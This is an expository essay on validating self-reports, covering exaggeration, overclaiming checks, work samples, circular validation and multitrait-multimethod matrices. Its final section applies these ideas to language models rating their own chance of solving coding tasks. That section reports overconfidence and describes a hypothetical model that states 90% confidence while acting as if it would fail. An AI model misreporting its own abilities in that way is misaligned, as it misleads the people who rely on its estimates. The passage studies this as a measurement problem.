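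*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), a meta-analysis of how people judge their own intelligence, found almost the same correlation, 0.30, across 115 samples with 36,833 participants. Its older studies came from an earlier meta-analysis that Zell and Krizan also used, so the two results are not fully independent. The 2024 paper also points out that correlations cannot detect a bias that everyone shares. If everybody overestimated their IQ by 15 points, the correlation would be the same as if nobody did.

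People who lack a skill often cannot tell that they lack it. *Why, how, and whether to assess digital health literacy* (Uitto, 2026) gives the example of a survey question that asks how easy people find it to judge whether online health information is reliable, from "very difficult" to "very easy". Somebody who believes every website she reads will find this very easy, so she can answer honestly and still receive the top score.

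If people don't know their ability, they have to base their ratings on something else, and part of it seems to be temperament. Herreen and Zajac (2017), in *The Reliability and Validity of a Self-Report Measure of Cognitive Abilities*, asked 93 adults aged 52 to 82 to rate how easy they found 19 kinds of mental task compared with most people their age. They also completed a personality questionnaire, and had taken reasoning and vocabulary tests about eight months earlier. Self-rated verbal knowledge was related to vocabulary scores, but self-rated reasoning had no detectable relation to reasoning scores.

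Personality predicted people's ratings of their own abilities even after Herreen and Zajac controlled for test performance, and overall it was the better predictor of the two. People who were more open to new experiences tended to rate themselves higher in every area, extraverts rated their verbal knowledge higher, and people prone to worry rated their reasoning lower. An employer who used such ratings to compare an outgoing applicant with an anxious one would partly be comparing their temperaments, even if both had answered honestly.

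The study was small and was designed to detect correlations of about 0.35 or more, so it could easily have missed a weak relation between rated and tested reasoning. It also measured personality by questionnaire, so someone who likes to pick high numbers might appear both extraverted and clever, although that habit would not explain why worriers rated themselves lower. When 53 of the participants answered again eight weeks later, their ratings were mostly stable. As with the faulty bathroom scale, this stability shows only that whatever raised or lowered the ratings was still there.

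### What the words and numbers mean to people

Some apparent failures of self-knowledge may really be misunderstandings about the question. Matsuyoshi and Watanabe (2020), in *People have modest, not good, insight into their face recognition ability*, gave 855 young adults in Japan two questionnaires about recognising faces, and the scores had a correlation of 0.82. In a second group of 180 people, who also took a test of memory for faces, the correlations between questionnaire and test were only −0.38 and −0.23. (They are negative because a high score on either questionnaire means poor recognition.)

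So people answered consistently, but what they reported was only loosely related to what the test measured. They may have been wrong about themselves. But the questionnaires ask whether people can follow the actors in a film or recognise a colleague they meet while shopping, and one asks how easily they can picture a red rose. The test requires people to memorise the faces of six strangers and recognise them from new angles. A person could answer accurately about films and colleagues and still do badly on the test.

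Broad words make the problem worse because people can choose the definition that suits them. Zell and Krizan mention athleticism, which people may define by the sports they are good at. A swimmer and a footballer can each sincerely claim to be more athletic than the other, and it would be odd to say that either is lying or lacks self-knowledge.

Response scales cause similar problems even when everyone understands the question. Two pupils who pay attention in class equally often may answer "often" and "sometimes" because they are used to different classmates. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (Boon-Falleur, Bouguen and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which pupils' standards changed between two surveys. After a programme to reduce bullying in schools, pupils reported more violence than before, while teachers' reports and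 objective measures showed less. The pupils had become better at recognising bullying. Researchers who had only the pupils' answers would have concluded that the programme had increased violence, even if every pupil had answered honestly in both surveys.

A company can reduce this problem by describing each point on the scale. If a 4 means "I have written a program that other people use every week", the rating depends less on the applicant's personal standards than if the 4 has no description. Unfortunately, the description also shows Chloe exactly what to claim.

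### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons not to try

Markle and Wang cite a book that gives three conditions for faking: respondents must think it is necessary, believe they can do it, and value what a good score would bring. A job application can easily meet all three. O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, likewise regard faking as mainly a problem when people think that someone important, such as a potential employer, will see their results. People writing dating profiles also want something from their readers, but they expect to meet them, and a date may notice a three-inch exaggeration in height, whereas nobody may ever check the ratings on a job application.

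In some experiments, researchers ask people to fake their answers to a questionnaire. These experiments show that people can raise their scores, but not how many job applicants actually do. To study that, researchers often compare applicants with current employees, who answer the same questions but already have a job. Applicants generally describe themselves more favourably.

Suppose that applicants for a programming job rate themselves 4.2 on average and the company's own programmers rate themselves 3.7. The half-point difference could be exaggeration by the applicants. But the employees are different people, and they may use the scale more strictly after years of working beside excellent programmers. They may also worry about what their manager will do with the answers. On the other hand, if the company hired them partly for their high ratings, they should score above the average applicant,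 and the half point would understate the exaggeration. Comparing the same people's answers on the application form and in an anonymous survey avoids these problems, though people may remember their first answers and try to appear consistent.

Exaggeration does the most damage when some applicants exaggerate more than others. If a woman honestly rates herself 4 and a weaker applicant enters 5 when he should have entered 3, he ranks above her, and the company may never learn that it interviewed the wrong person. Even equal exaggeration loses information near the top of a five-point scale, because applicants whose honest ratings would be 4 and 5 both enter 5 if each tries to add a point.

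When nothing is at stake, people may not bother to answer carefully. Markle and Wang looked for signs of this among 4,729 students at ten American colleges and universities, who had completed a questionnaire on topics such as study habits, stress and commitment to college. It had 183 statements, each with six options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and should have taken about half an hour. Only 14 students finished within 15 minutes, and only 112 within 20. Four students chose the same option every time. Forty-seven students, or 1%, scored in the top quarter on all ten scales, which the researchers took as a sign of exaggeration.

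They conclude that low effort and distortion pose a minimal threat in such settings. This is encouraging, but the evidence does not fully support it. Participation was usually voluntary, so the least motivated students probably didn't take part. The system recorded only when each student started and finished, so a student who rushed through the questions but left the page open during a break would have appeared to answer carefully.

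Their check on variety also cannot be used to distinguish sincere answers from an obvious kind of carelessness, clicking at random. A student who does this uses all six options about equally, and 27% of the students had answers at least that varied. Most of them were probably sincere, because half the statements had reversed wording and an honest student would agree with some and disagree with others.

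The count of very high scorers has a different weakness. A score was "high" if it fell in the top quarter of a comparison group. If the students in that group exaggerated as much as everyone else, the threshold would already include the exaggeration, and the number of high scorers would look normal. Markle and Wang had no outside measure of the students' skills, so they could not check whether this happened. Markle also co-wrote a report on the validity of the questionnaire.

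### Checks inside a questionnaire

Designers can build checks into the questionnaire. The most ingenious is probably the *overclaiming technique*, which the psychologist Delroy Paulhus and his colleagues developed. Respondents report which items on a list they know, but some of the items do not exist.

The company could list twenty Python tools, fifteen of them real and five invented, and ask applicants to tick the ones they have used. Let *h* be the share of real tools that an applicant ticks and *f* the share of invented ones. A simple way to score the answers is:

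accuracy = h − f

bias = (h + f) ÷ 2

Accuracy is high when a person claims real tools and not invented ones. Bias is high when a person claims a lot of tools, whether or not they exist. Here are three made-up applicants:

| Applicant | Real tools ticked | Invented tools ticked | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 1 of 5 (0.20) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Greg | 15 of 15 (1.00) | 4 of 5 (0.80) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
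| Hana | 6 of 15 (0.40) | 0 of 5 (0.00) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If the company counted ticks, Greg would rank first with 19, ahead of Farah with 13 and Hana with 6. Scoring by accuracy puts Farah first and Greg last. Greg may have used all fifteen tools, but he also ticked four that nobody has used, so his other ticks are weak evidence.

The technique works because the right answer for an invented tool is known in advance for every applicant, like the mass of the reference weight that exposes a faulty scale. But the technique doesn't show why someone ticked an invented name. Greg may have lied, clicked carelessly, or confused the name with a similar one. With only five invented tools, chance also has a large effect on accuracy. Two more mistakes would reduce Farah's accuracy to 0.20, the same as Greg's.

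The technique also misses dishonest applicants who look up every name before ticking it, because they can avoid the invented tools and still claim to have used all the real ones. And an applicant who truthfully reports having used fifteen tools may still write bad programs with them.

An *attention check* is a question with an obvious required answer, such as "Please select 'disagree' on this line", used to catch people who are not reading. With six options, a person who clicks at random has a one in six chance of passing one check but only a one in 216 chance of passing three. People may also fail because they misread the instruction or found it silly. Attention checks do not detect deliberate exaggeration, because a person can read every question carefully and still lie. Pairs of opposite statements, such as "I plan my work" and "I rarely plan my work", also catch some careless respondents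 and people who agree with whatever they read.

*Forced choice* makes exaggeration harder rather than detecting it. The applicant has to choose between two equally attractive statements, for example "I find faults quickly" and "I write code that others can easily read", so she can't claim both. Markle and Wang note that researchers have explored the format in hiring, and they suggest that it might help in education. Much depends on whether the statements are equally attractive. If the job advertisement asked for someone to repair old code, applicants can guess that the first statement is the better choice.

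Forced choice also discards some information that an employer wants. A programmer who is excellent at two skills and one who is poor at both may make the same choice, because they report only which skill is stronger. With the simplest scoring, everyone has the same total score across all the skills, so the totals cannot show who is the better programmer. More elaborate statistical models recover part of this information but require further assumptions.

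Some questionnaires include a separate scale for the tendency to give socially desirable answers. Markle and Wang point out that such scales are also self-reports and may partly measure personality. A person who claims never to be late may be exaggerating or may be very punctual.

Ben, who sincerely thinks he is an expert, could pass all of these checks. He reads the instructions, ticks only the tools he has used and answers consistently. The checks mostly test candour and effort, so they may not reveal that he is mistaken about how well he programs.

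### When asking works better than testing

All this might suggest that watching people is always better than asking them, and most researchers seem to think so. Before analysing their data, Boon-Falleur and colleagues polled 114 researchers about measuring self-control, perseverance and conscientiousness in schoolchildren, and 76% ranked a behavioural task above a questionnaire for the children.

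The data were 3,997 sets of measurements from 97 French middle schools in poorer areas. In the task, pupils heard that arithmetic was good for their brains, then spent three blocks of three minutes choosing between simple subtraction problems and entertaining videos. They also answered questions about themselves, and a teacher rated each of them. Boon-Falleur and colleagues compared the results with school records and the time pupils said they spent on homework.

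| Measure | Correlation with reported homework time | Correlation with good discipline in school records |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' questionnaire | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Teachers' questionnaire | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.40 to 0.47 |
| Behavioural task | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The task did worst overall, which is a reason to ask people instead. But the pupils' answers did clearly better only on homework time, which the pupils also reported themselves. As Boon-Falleur and colleagues acknowledge, a pupil who wants to look good may exaggerate both. On discipline, where the records did not depend on what pupils said, their answers did only slightly better, and not for every trait. Asking teachers worked much better than asking pupils, and the teachers' ratings also predicted how pupils' discipline and grades changed in the following year.

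One explanation for the poor results of such tasks is that questionnaires capture *typical performance*, what a person usually does, while tests capture *maximum performance*, the best they can do. O'Connor and colleagues draw this distinction for emotional intelligence. A test may show that a manager knows how to calm an angry colleague, but a questionnaire may better indicate whether he usually does it. O'Connor and colleagues recommend that non-experts who want a general measure start with self-report. However, some of the evidence that self-report predicts outcomes concerns job satisfaction, which employees also report themselves.

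The distinction applies less well to the French task, because the pupils were free to watch videos and nobody was demanding their best. A simpler explanation is that nine minutes is short compared with the months of experience a pupil and her teacher can draw on when they describe how she usually works.

This suggests that the company hiring programmers should test for some qualities and ask about others. A one-hour test is better than any rating for finding out whether an applicant can write a working program in that time, which is a matter of maximum performance. But the company may learn very little from a test about whether she habitually checks her code when nobody is watching, because she knows she is being tested. Former colleagues could probably tell the company more about that, if they are willing to be frank.

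Markle and Wang argue that a self-report can be useful even when it is inaccurate, as long as it predicts something that matters. This is reasonable for a college that wants to know which students may need help. But a relationship found when nothing was at stake may not hold when a job depends on the answers, because the people who would do the job worst may have the most to gain from exaggerating.

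O'Connor and colleagues say an advantage of ability tests is that people cannot fake them, since everyone is trying to get the highest score they can. That protects a test against people who want to look better than they are, but someone who wants to look worse can still give wrong answers on purpose.

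## Why independent evidence is needed and what makes it independent

Suppose the company hiring Python programmers no longer trusts its single question and sends every applicant two long questionnaires about programming from different publishers. The two sets of scores agree well, but someone who exaggerates on one questionnaire will probably exaggerate on the other, and then part of the agreement comes from the exaggeration.

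### What two questionnaires cannot reveal

Let A be an applicant's ability and B the applicant's reporting bias, which is positive for someone who overstates their ability and negative for someone who understates it. If e₁ and e₂ are random errors, the scores on the two questionnaires are:

X₁ = A + B + e₁

X₂ = A + B + e₂

Suppose that ability has a variance of 1 among the applicants, that the bias and each random error have a variance of 0.5, and that all of these are unrelated. Each score then has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The *covariance* of two scores measures how much they rise and fall together, and here only the parts they share contribute to it. The questionnaires share ability and the bias, so their covariance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Dividing this by 2, the variance of each score, gives a correlation of 0.75.

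A manager who has never thought about B will attribute all of this agreement to ability. In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and the true value is the square root of the correlation between two equivalent tests. She will therefore calculate √0.75 and conclude that each questionnaire has a correlation of 0.87 with ability. The true figure is 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71. If she picks two applicants at random and predicts that the higher scorer is the better programmer, she will expect to be right about 83% of the time, but she will be right about 75% of the time.

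Sending out more questionnaires makes her more confident but does little to improve the measurement. The average of ten questionnaires correlates 0.80 with ability, but by the same reasoning she would estimate 0.98. Averaging removes the random errors and leaves the bias, just as it left the 3 cm from the heels in the measurements of height.

Studying the scores more closely would not help either, because they depend only on the variance of A + B, which is 1.5. The scores would have the same variances and correlation if all of that variance were ability, in which case the manager would be right, or if all of it were bias, in which case the questionnaires would be useless for finding good programmers.

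Only differences in exaggeration contribute to the variance of B. If every applicant adds one point, B has no variance, the ranking stays the same, and the correlation between a questionnaire and ability rises from 0.71 to 0.82. The company would still interview too many people if it invited everyone above a fixed score. If some applicants add two points and others add none, weaker programmers can rank above better ones.

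### What a work sample adds

Now suppose the company also watches each applicant write a program for an hour and scores the result. If this work sample depends only on ability and a random error, again with a variance of 0.5, its score is:

Y = A + e₃

The work sample shares only A with a questionnaire, so their covariance is 1.0. Writing Cov for covariance, the company can calculate:

Cov(X₁, X₂) − Cov(X₁, Y) = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5

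Reporting bias, B, accounts for a quarter of the variance in each questionnaire's scores. Nobody could have found this from the questionnaires alone.

The calculation has assumptions of its own:

- *The work sample is free of the bias.* Applicants who exaggerate on a form gain nothing from it when they write a program.
- *Bias is unrelated to ability.* If weaker programmers exaggerate more, so that the covariance of A and B is −0.2, the result is 0.3 instead of 0.5.
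- *The random errors are unrelated.* Someone who completes both questionnaires on the same gloomy morning may mark herself down on both, and the calculation will count her mood as reporting bias.
- *The scores use the same units.* If a point of ability raises the work-sample score by only 0.8, the result is 0.7.

With a second work sample, the company can drop the assumption about units. If the errors of the two work samples are unrelated, the variance of ability in the questionnaire's units is Cov(X₁, Y₁) × Cov(X₁, Y₂) ÷ Cov(Y₁, Y₂). When a point of ability raises the two work-sample scores by 0.8 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1, the correct variance.

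The work sample does not have to be precise. Suppose an hour is too short and the random error has a variance of 3 instead of 0.5. The correlation between the work sample and a questionnaire drops from 0.58 to 0.35, which looks poor, but their covariance is still 1.0, so the estimate of the bias is still 0.5 on average. The company does need more applicants to estimate the bias equally well. With 100 applicants, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.18 if the error variance is 0.5 and by about 0.29 if it is 3.

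### When the check contains the same bias

Instead of setting a work sample, the company might ask for references from former managers. Suppose that the managers are busy, so they let the candidates draft their own references and then sign them. The reference score now contains the candidate's bias:

Y = A + B + e₃

The references' covariance with a questionnaire is 1.5, so the estimated bias is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The company concludes that its applicants are honest, although they exaggerate as much as before. The references also correlate more strongly with a questionnaire (0.75) than the precise work sample does (0.58). A company that judged its checks by their agreement with the questionnaires would keep the references and abandon the work sample.

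Checking a measure against evidence that has the same errors is *circular validation*, and it is often hard to spot. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, reprinted data on five personality traits from an inventory (a long questionnaire), self-ratings and peer ratings. The inventory's average correlation was 0.52 with the self-ratings but only 0.33 with the peer ratings. Campbell and Fiske regarded the correlations with self-ratings as inflated, because the same person supplied both scores. Peers also see only part of someone's life, so shared bias may not explain the whole difference.

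Judges can lose their independence by seeing each other's work. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, 124 first-year students of clinical psychology rated themselves on 22 traits, and three teammates who had lived with them for six days rated them too. Assessment staff saw both sets of ratings before making their own. Averaged over the traits, the staff's ratings correlated 0.43 with the teammates' ratings, while the teammates' ratings correlated only 0.21 with the students' own. The staff may have followed the teammates, or both may have noticed things that the students did not see in themselves. Campbell and Fiske presumed that the ratings had little influence on the staff, who had so much other evidence, but sensibly relied most on the comparison between students and teammates.

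Judges can make the same errors without any contact with each other. Dell and Rambachan discuss researchers who have several AI models label the same documents and treat agreement as a sign that the labels are right. Suppose that each model correctly classifies 90% of newspaper articles as either about economic policy uncertainty or not. If the models make their errors independently, any two will agree on 82% of the articles, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A researcher who knew that the models were equally accurate and better than chance could calculate their 90% accuracy from the 82% agreement without seeing any correct labels. With three or more models, she could estimate each one's error rate even if the rates differed.

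But if all the models fail on the same 10% of articles, they always agree, and the same reasoning gives an accuracy of 100%. Dell and Rambachan cite research showing that leading models tend to fail on the same items, and that more capable models make more similar errors. Leading models have similar designs and overlapping training data, and developers have trained some of them on the output of others.

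In all these cases, the correlations alone can't show whether a check is independent, so the company has to ask who produced the evidence, what they had already seen and what they stood to gain. A program that an applicant submits from home is poor evidence if a friend may have written it. A reference from a manager who has not seen the application is better, even though managers have their own reasons to exaggerate, such as wanting to be rid of someone. If a manager's exaggeration is unrelated to the applicant's, it acts like random error in the calculation. Independent evidence can therefore be biased, as long as its errors do not come from the same source as the applicant's.

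Independence is also a matter of degree. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between measures that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measures that are as different as possible. Most comparisons fall between the two. Comparing two questionnaires is closer to a test of reliability, while comparing a questionnaire with a work sample is closer to a test of validity.

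### What each kind of evidence can test

Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for validity. Applied to the Python questionnaires, they test different assumptions:

| Kind of evidence | What the company could look at | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the scores look plausible to experienced programmers | The procedure contains no gross mistake |
| Content | Whether the questions cover the whole definition of the skill and nothing else | The questions match the definition |
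| Convergent | Whether scores rise with results on a work sample | Applicants know their ability and state it |
| Discriminant | Whether scores are nearly unrelated to general self-confidence | The scores do not reflect some other trait |
| Predictive | Whether new staff with higher scores finish more work in their first year | The scores are relevant to the job |
| Hypothesis | Whether scores support an accepted claim, such as that practice improves programming | The scores behave as a measure of skill should |
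| Consequential | Who gets hired, and how applicants change their answers once they know the scores matter | Using the scores does no unacceptable harm |

Face and content evidence come from inspecting the questions and the scores, so they cannot reveal a plausible lie, such as an applicant answering 4 when the true answer is 3. Jacobs and Wallach describe face validity as subjective and treat it as a minimum requirement, because a measure whose results look absurd is unlikely to pass any other test.

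Convergent evidence is hard to use for a new measure, because people distrust the measure if it disagrees with an established one and don't need it if the two agree perfectly. Disagreement also doesn't show which measure is wrong. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who had a low value-added score, which was based on her pupils' test results. Her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought she was excellent. They might all have been charmed by a likeable person who taught badly, but the score is more doubtful than their judgement, because they saw her work from different positions and other scores from such models had swung wildly from one year to the next.

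Discriminant evidence requires someone to decide how strong a correlation ought to be. Jacobs and Wallach would expect a measure of socioeconomic status to correlate somewhat with gender and more strongly with race in the United States. A measure that correlated perfectly with gender, or not at all with race, would be suspect.

Predictive evidence mainly shows whether a measure is useful. Python scores might predict salaries because confident people both rate themselves highly and ask for more money. The company could then use the scores to predict pay, but it would have no evidence that they measure skill. Jacobs and Wallach concede that the line between predictive and hypothesis evidence is blurred, since it depends on whether a prediction counts as an interesting hypothesis.

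Researchers disagree most about whether consequences belong on the list. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for how people use it. Jacobs and Wallach's example of the wheelchair user fits his argument. A kitchen designer could measure the user's standing height perfectly and still be wrong to base the height of her worktop on it.

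The consequences of using a measure can also be evidence about what it measures. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study in which a widely used value-added system gave consistently lower scores to teachers in schools with more pupils who were poor, non-white or learning English. They think it far more likely that the scores reflect inequalities outside the teachers' control than that effective teachers avoid those schools. If so, the scores partly measure something other than teaching. Checking only the accuracy of the test marks would not have revealed this.

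### Several traits and several methods

A rating and a test can correlate for reasons other than measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske address this problem with the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*, a table of correlations among measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. One of their examples uses Mayo's data on 166 people, in which intelligence and effort were each measured by peer ratings and objective measures.

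| | Rated intelligence | Rated effort | Measured intelligence | Measured effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated intelligence | (0.85) | | | |
| Rated effort | 0.66 | (0.84) | | |
| Measured intelligence | **0.46** | 0.29 | | |
| Measured effort | 0.46 | **0.40** | 0.10 | |

The bracketed figures are reliabilities, which are available only for the ratings. The bold figures show how well two methods agree about the same trait. Taken alone, 0.46 and 0.40 would be fairly good evidence that peers can judge both intelligence and effort.

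Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table. First, the bold figures should be clearly above zero, as they are here. Second, they should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. This table fails that requirement, because rated intelligence correlates as strongly with measured effort (0.46) as with measured intelligence. Third, the bold figures should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The ratings fall far short of this, since rated intelligence and rated effort have a correlation of 0.66. Fourth, the traits should show the same pattern of relationships whatever the method, which can be checked only with at least three traits.

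Intelligence and effort appear almost unrelated on the objective measures, with a correlation of 0.10. Peers' ratings of the two traits are closely related, probably because of the *halo effect*, in which people who think well of someone rate them highly on everything. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices, which he thought unreasonably high. In the company's equations, a halo is a B that a rater adds to the rating of every trait.

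Shared error of this kind can arise without dishonesty, and even without human subjects. In one experiment that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, a researcher measured animals' hunger and thirst with an activity wheel. The two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements on the wheel did. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. The wheel may largely have measured how much each animal ran, whatever its reason for running.

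Campbell and Fiske found that the method of measurement usually affected scores more than the trait did. Although they did not deliberately pick bad examples, their literature search was not exhaustive, and their data are now very old. Psychology journals gave a more favourable impression, which Campbell and Fiske attributed partly to researchers reporting a single correlation for one trait without the rest of the correlation table.

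Later researchers have tried to separate traits from methods with statistical models. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh and colleagues, 2026) says that these models often fail to reach a solution and that experts disagree on which version to use, and it proposes an extended form of the original matrix instead. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

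The company could build a small matrix by asking applicants to rate their Python skills and their knowledge of databases, then setting a short task in each. If the two ratings correlated much more strongly than the two task scores, the company would have good reason to suspect that some applicants tend to rate themselves highly on any skill.

### How much evidence a claim needs

No number of correlations makes a measure valid once and for all, and some claims need much less support than others. In *Measurement to Meaning*, a framework for evaluating AI systems, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask for more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. In their example, an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. They consider it reasonable to claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from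 a textbook, but a much larger leap to claim that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert.

The kind of evidence needed also depends on the claim. If the claim is only about what was measured, Salaudeen and colleagues mainly ask whether the test covers the relevant material and whether the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about some other performance that people can observe directly, the test should also predict that performance. A claim about a construct such as reasoning needs the most evidence, including convergent and discriminant evidence.

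Even their modest claim is less secure than they suggest. They say olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques such as linear algebra, but the organisers choose problems that pupils can solve without university mathematics. A system might therefore do well in the olympiad and still be poor at linear algebra. It would take little effort to check this by giving the system some questions from the textbook.

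Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a test can support a narrow claim even if it fails to support the broadest one. The company needs little more than honest records to claim that "this applicant solved seven of our ten exercises in an hour." To claim that "this applicant can write short programs," it needs exercises that are typical of short programs. To claim that "this applicant will be a good programmer here," it needs evidence about the job. The researchers also want stricter evidence where mistakes could do more harm, so a claim about reasoning in medical triage has to meet a higher standard than one about a puzzle game. They give no numerical threshold, and they describe their own ratings of the evidence as subjective.

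Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a way to see where the gaps are. He recommends setting out the whole argument from people's responses to the conclusion or decision, with the assumption behind each inference, and then judging whether the argument is complete and each step plausible. For the work sample, the argument might go like this:

1. The score correctly records how well the applicant's program works.
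2. The applicant would get a similar score on another day with another task of the same kind.
3. People who do well on such tasks do well in the job.
4. Choosing people by this score gives the company better programmers than its present method.

Each step needs different evidence. A second marker can check the first step, and a second task can check the second. The third requires a record of how people perform after the company hires them, and the last requires a comparison with people hired through the current process.

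Strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence elsewhere. Ten markers could score every program and agree almost perfectly without the company learning anything about the job. The chain also helps explain why wide gaps need more evidence. If each of the four steps had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would be only 66%. Kane does not count an interpretation as valid if it is poorly defined or if its inferences are doubtful, so leaving a step out of the argument does not solve the problem.

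### The objection that every check needs a check

A sceptic could object that this checking never ends, because every standard needs to be checked against another. The company checks its questionnaires against a work sample, but the work sample is a good standard only if an hour is long enough and the markers are competent. It could check the markers against expert programmers, but then it would have to check the experts. Cronbach and Meehl quote another writer on the "infinite frustration" of relating every standard to a more ultimate one.

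The standard used to check a test may be no better than the test itself. For example, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a figure they are copying are compulsively rigid, and she uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. The psychiatrist has rated one patient as rigid who did not count the dots. He explains that the patient was generally easy-going but had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots.

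Cronbach and Meehl propose using no single measure as the standard for judging the others. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all agree to some extent, they probably all reflect some common factor, and none of them has to be beyond doubt. This is also how people could first accept the thermometer because it agreed with touch, and later trust it more than touch.

Agreement between measures is good evidence when the measures would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a questionnaire, a work sample and an independent reference all favour the same applicant. For that conclusion to be wrong, she would have to have exaggerated on the questionnaire, been lucky with the task and had an overgenerous manager. Each of these is quite possible, but all three together are much less likely. Agreement is weaker evidence when the measures share a source of error, because one fault could then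 produce all of it.

The company can also calculate how much it matters if a check is not fully independent. Suppose it has only questionnaires and references, and the covariance is 1.5 between the questionnaires but 1.25 between a questionnaire and the references, a difference of 0.25. If the references contain none of the applicants' bias, the variance of the bias is 0.25 and a questionnaire correlates 0.79 with ability. If the references contain half of each applicant's bias, the variance of the bias is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.71. The correlation would fall below 0.6 only if the references contained more than about two thirds of the bias.

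Dell and Rambachan describe this approach for labels from AI models, where researchers can allow for a limited amount of shared error and report a range instead of a single figure. They can also report how much shared error would overturn their conclusion. The company then only has to judge whether candidates could plausibly have influenced the references enough to overturn its conclusion, rather than prove that the references are independent. Telephoning a few managers might settle it.

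Some trust is still necessary. Dell and Rambachan point out that if a measure may contain any kind of error, researchers cannot correct it with check data that may also contain any kind of error. They advise researchers to focus on a fairly small, closely supervised set of checks with an explicit rule for what counts as correct. Such checks show how well a measure follows the rule, but others can still argue that the rule is wrong.

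Calculations of this sort don't help with an error that affects every measure and that nobody has thought of. Suppose the questionnaires, the work sample instructions and the reference form are all in difficult English. A good programmer with weak English might misread the questions, misunderstand the task and choose a referee who also struggles with the form. Her low scores would agree with one another, and the company, using its equations, would count her English as part of her ability. It would discover the mistake only if somebody thought to give her the same task in her own language.

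## What language models say about their own abilities

Suppose the company now wants a language model to do some of its programming. Before handing over a task, a manager can ask the model how likely it is to succeed, much as applicants rate themselves on the application form. An answer of "90%" is evidence that the model can do the task only if a model that couldn't do it would tend to give a lower figure.

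Three models that cannot do the task might all answer 90%, for different reasons:

- *Lack of self-knowledge.* Nothing in the model separates this task from the ones it can do.
- *A learned style of answering.* Training has favoured confident replies, so the model gives about 90% for almost everything, even if it contains some information about which tasks it will fail.
- *A contradiction.* The model answers 90% but otherwise treats the task as beyond it, for example by declining the same task when failure costs money.

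Only the contradiction resembles the dishonesty of Chloe, the applicant who knows she is a 3 and enters a 5. One answer isn't enough for the manager to tell the three models apart, but she can learn a lot by comparing many answers with the results.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model might predict a 0.9 chance of success on each of two tasks, which it solves, and 0.7 on each of two others, which it fails. Its average prediction is 0.8 and its success rate is 0.5, so it overestimates its success rate by 0.3. This is a failure of *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual success rates. But the model has perfect *discrimination*, which is how well its predictions separate the tasks it solves from those it fails, because both solved tasks have higher predictions than both failed ones.

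The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Another common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Here are three made-up models that each solve two tasks out of four:

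| Model | Predictions on solved tasks | Predictions on failed tasks | Overestimate | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.275 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Models A and C have the same Brier score but opposite faults. A is ideal if the manager wants to pick the two most promising tasks, while C is useless for that. If she wants to know how many of the four programs will work, C gives the right number and A is far off. Once she has some records, she can correct A by subtracting 0.3 from every prediction, as the owner of the faulty scale can subtract 2 kg, but no correction of this kind would help with C.

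### Coding tasks and paid contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured both properties in models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They showed each model 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. Separately, they had the model attempt the tasks. (Some of the models can write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Barkan and colleagues switched this off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before "predicting" whether it would.)

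Every model overestimated its success rate, but most distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at estimating their success rate or at distinguishing tasks by difficulty, except among Claude models, where both improved with general ability. Most Claude models were still worse at distinguishing easier tasks from harder ones than several Llama and GPT models.

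In a second experiment, each model was offered nine coding contracts in sequence. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model gave its probability of success, accepted or declined, and saw the result if it had accepted. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the tested models could solve and 193 that none could. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models that came out later. The 512 sequences covered every possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks (2⁹). Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even on average, the same result as declining everything. A model that always knew which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

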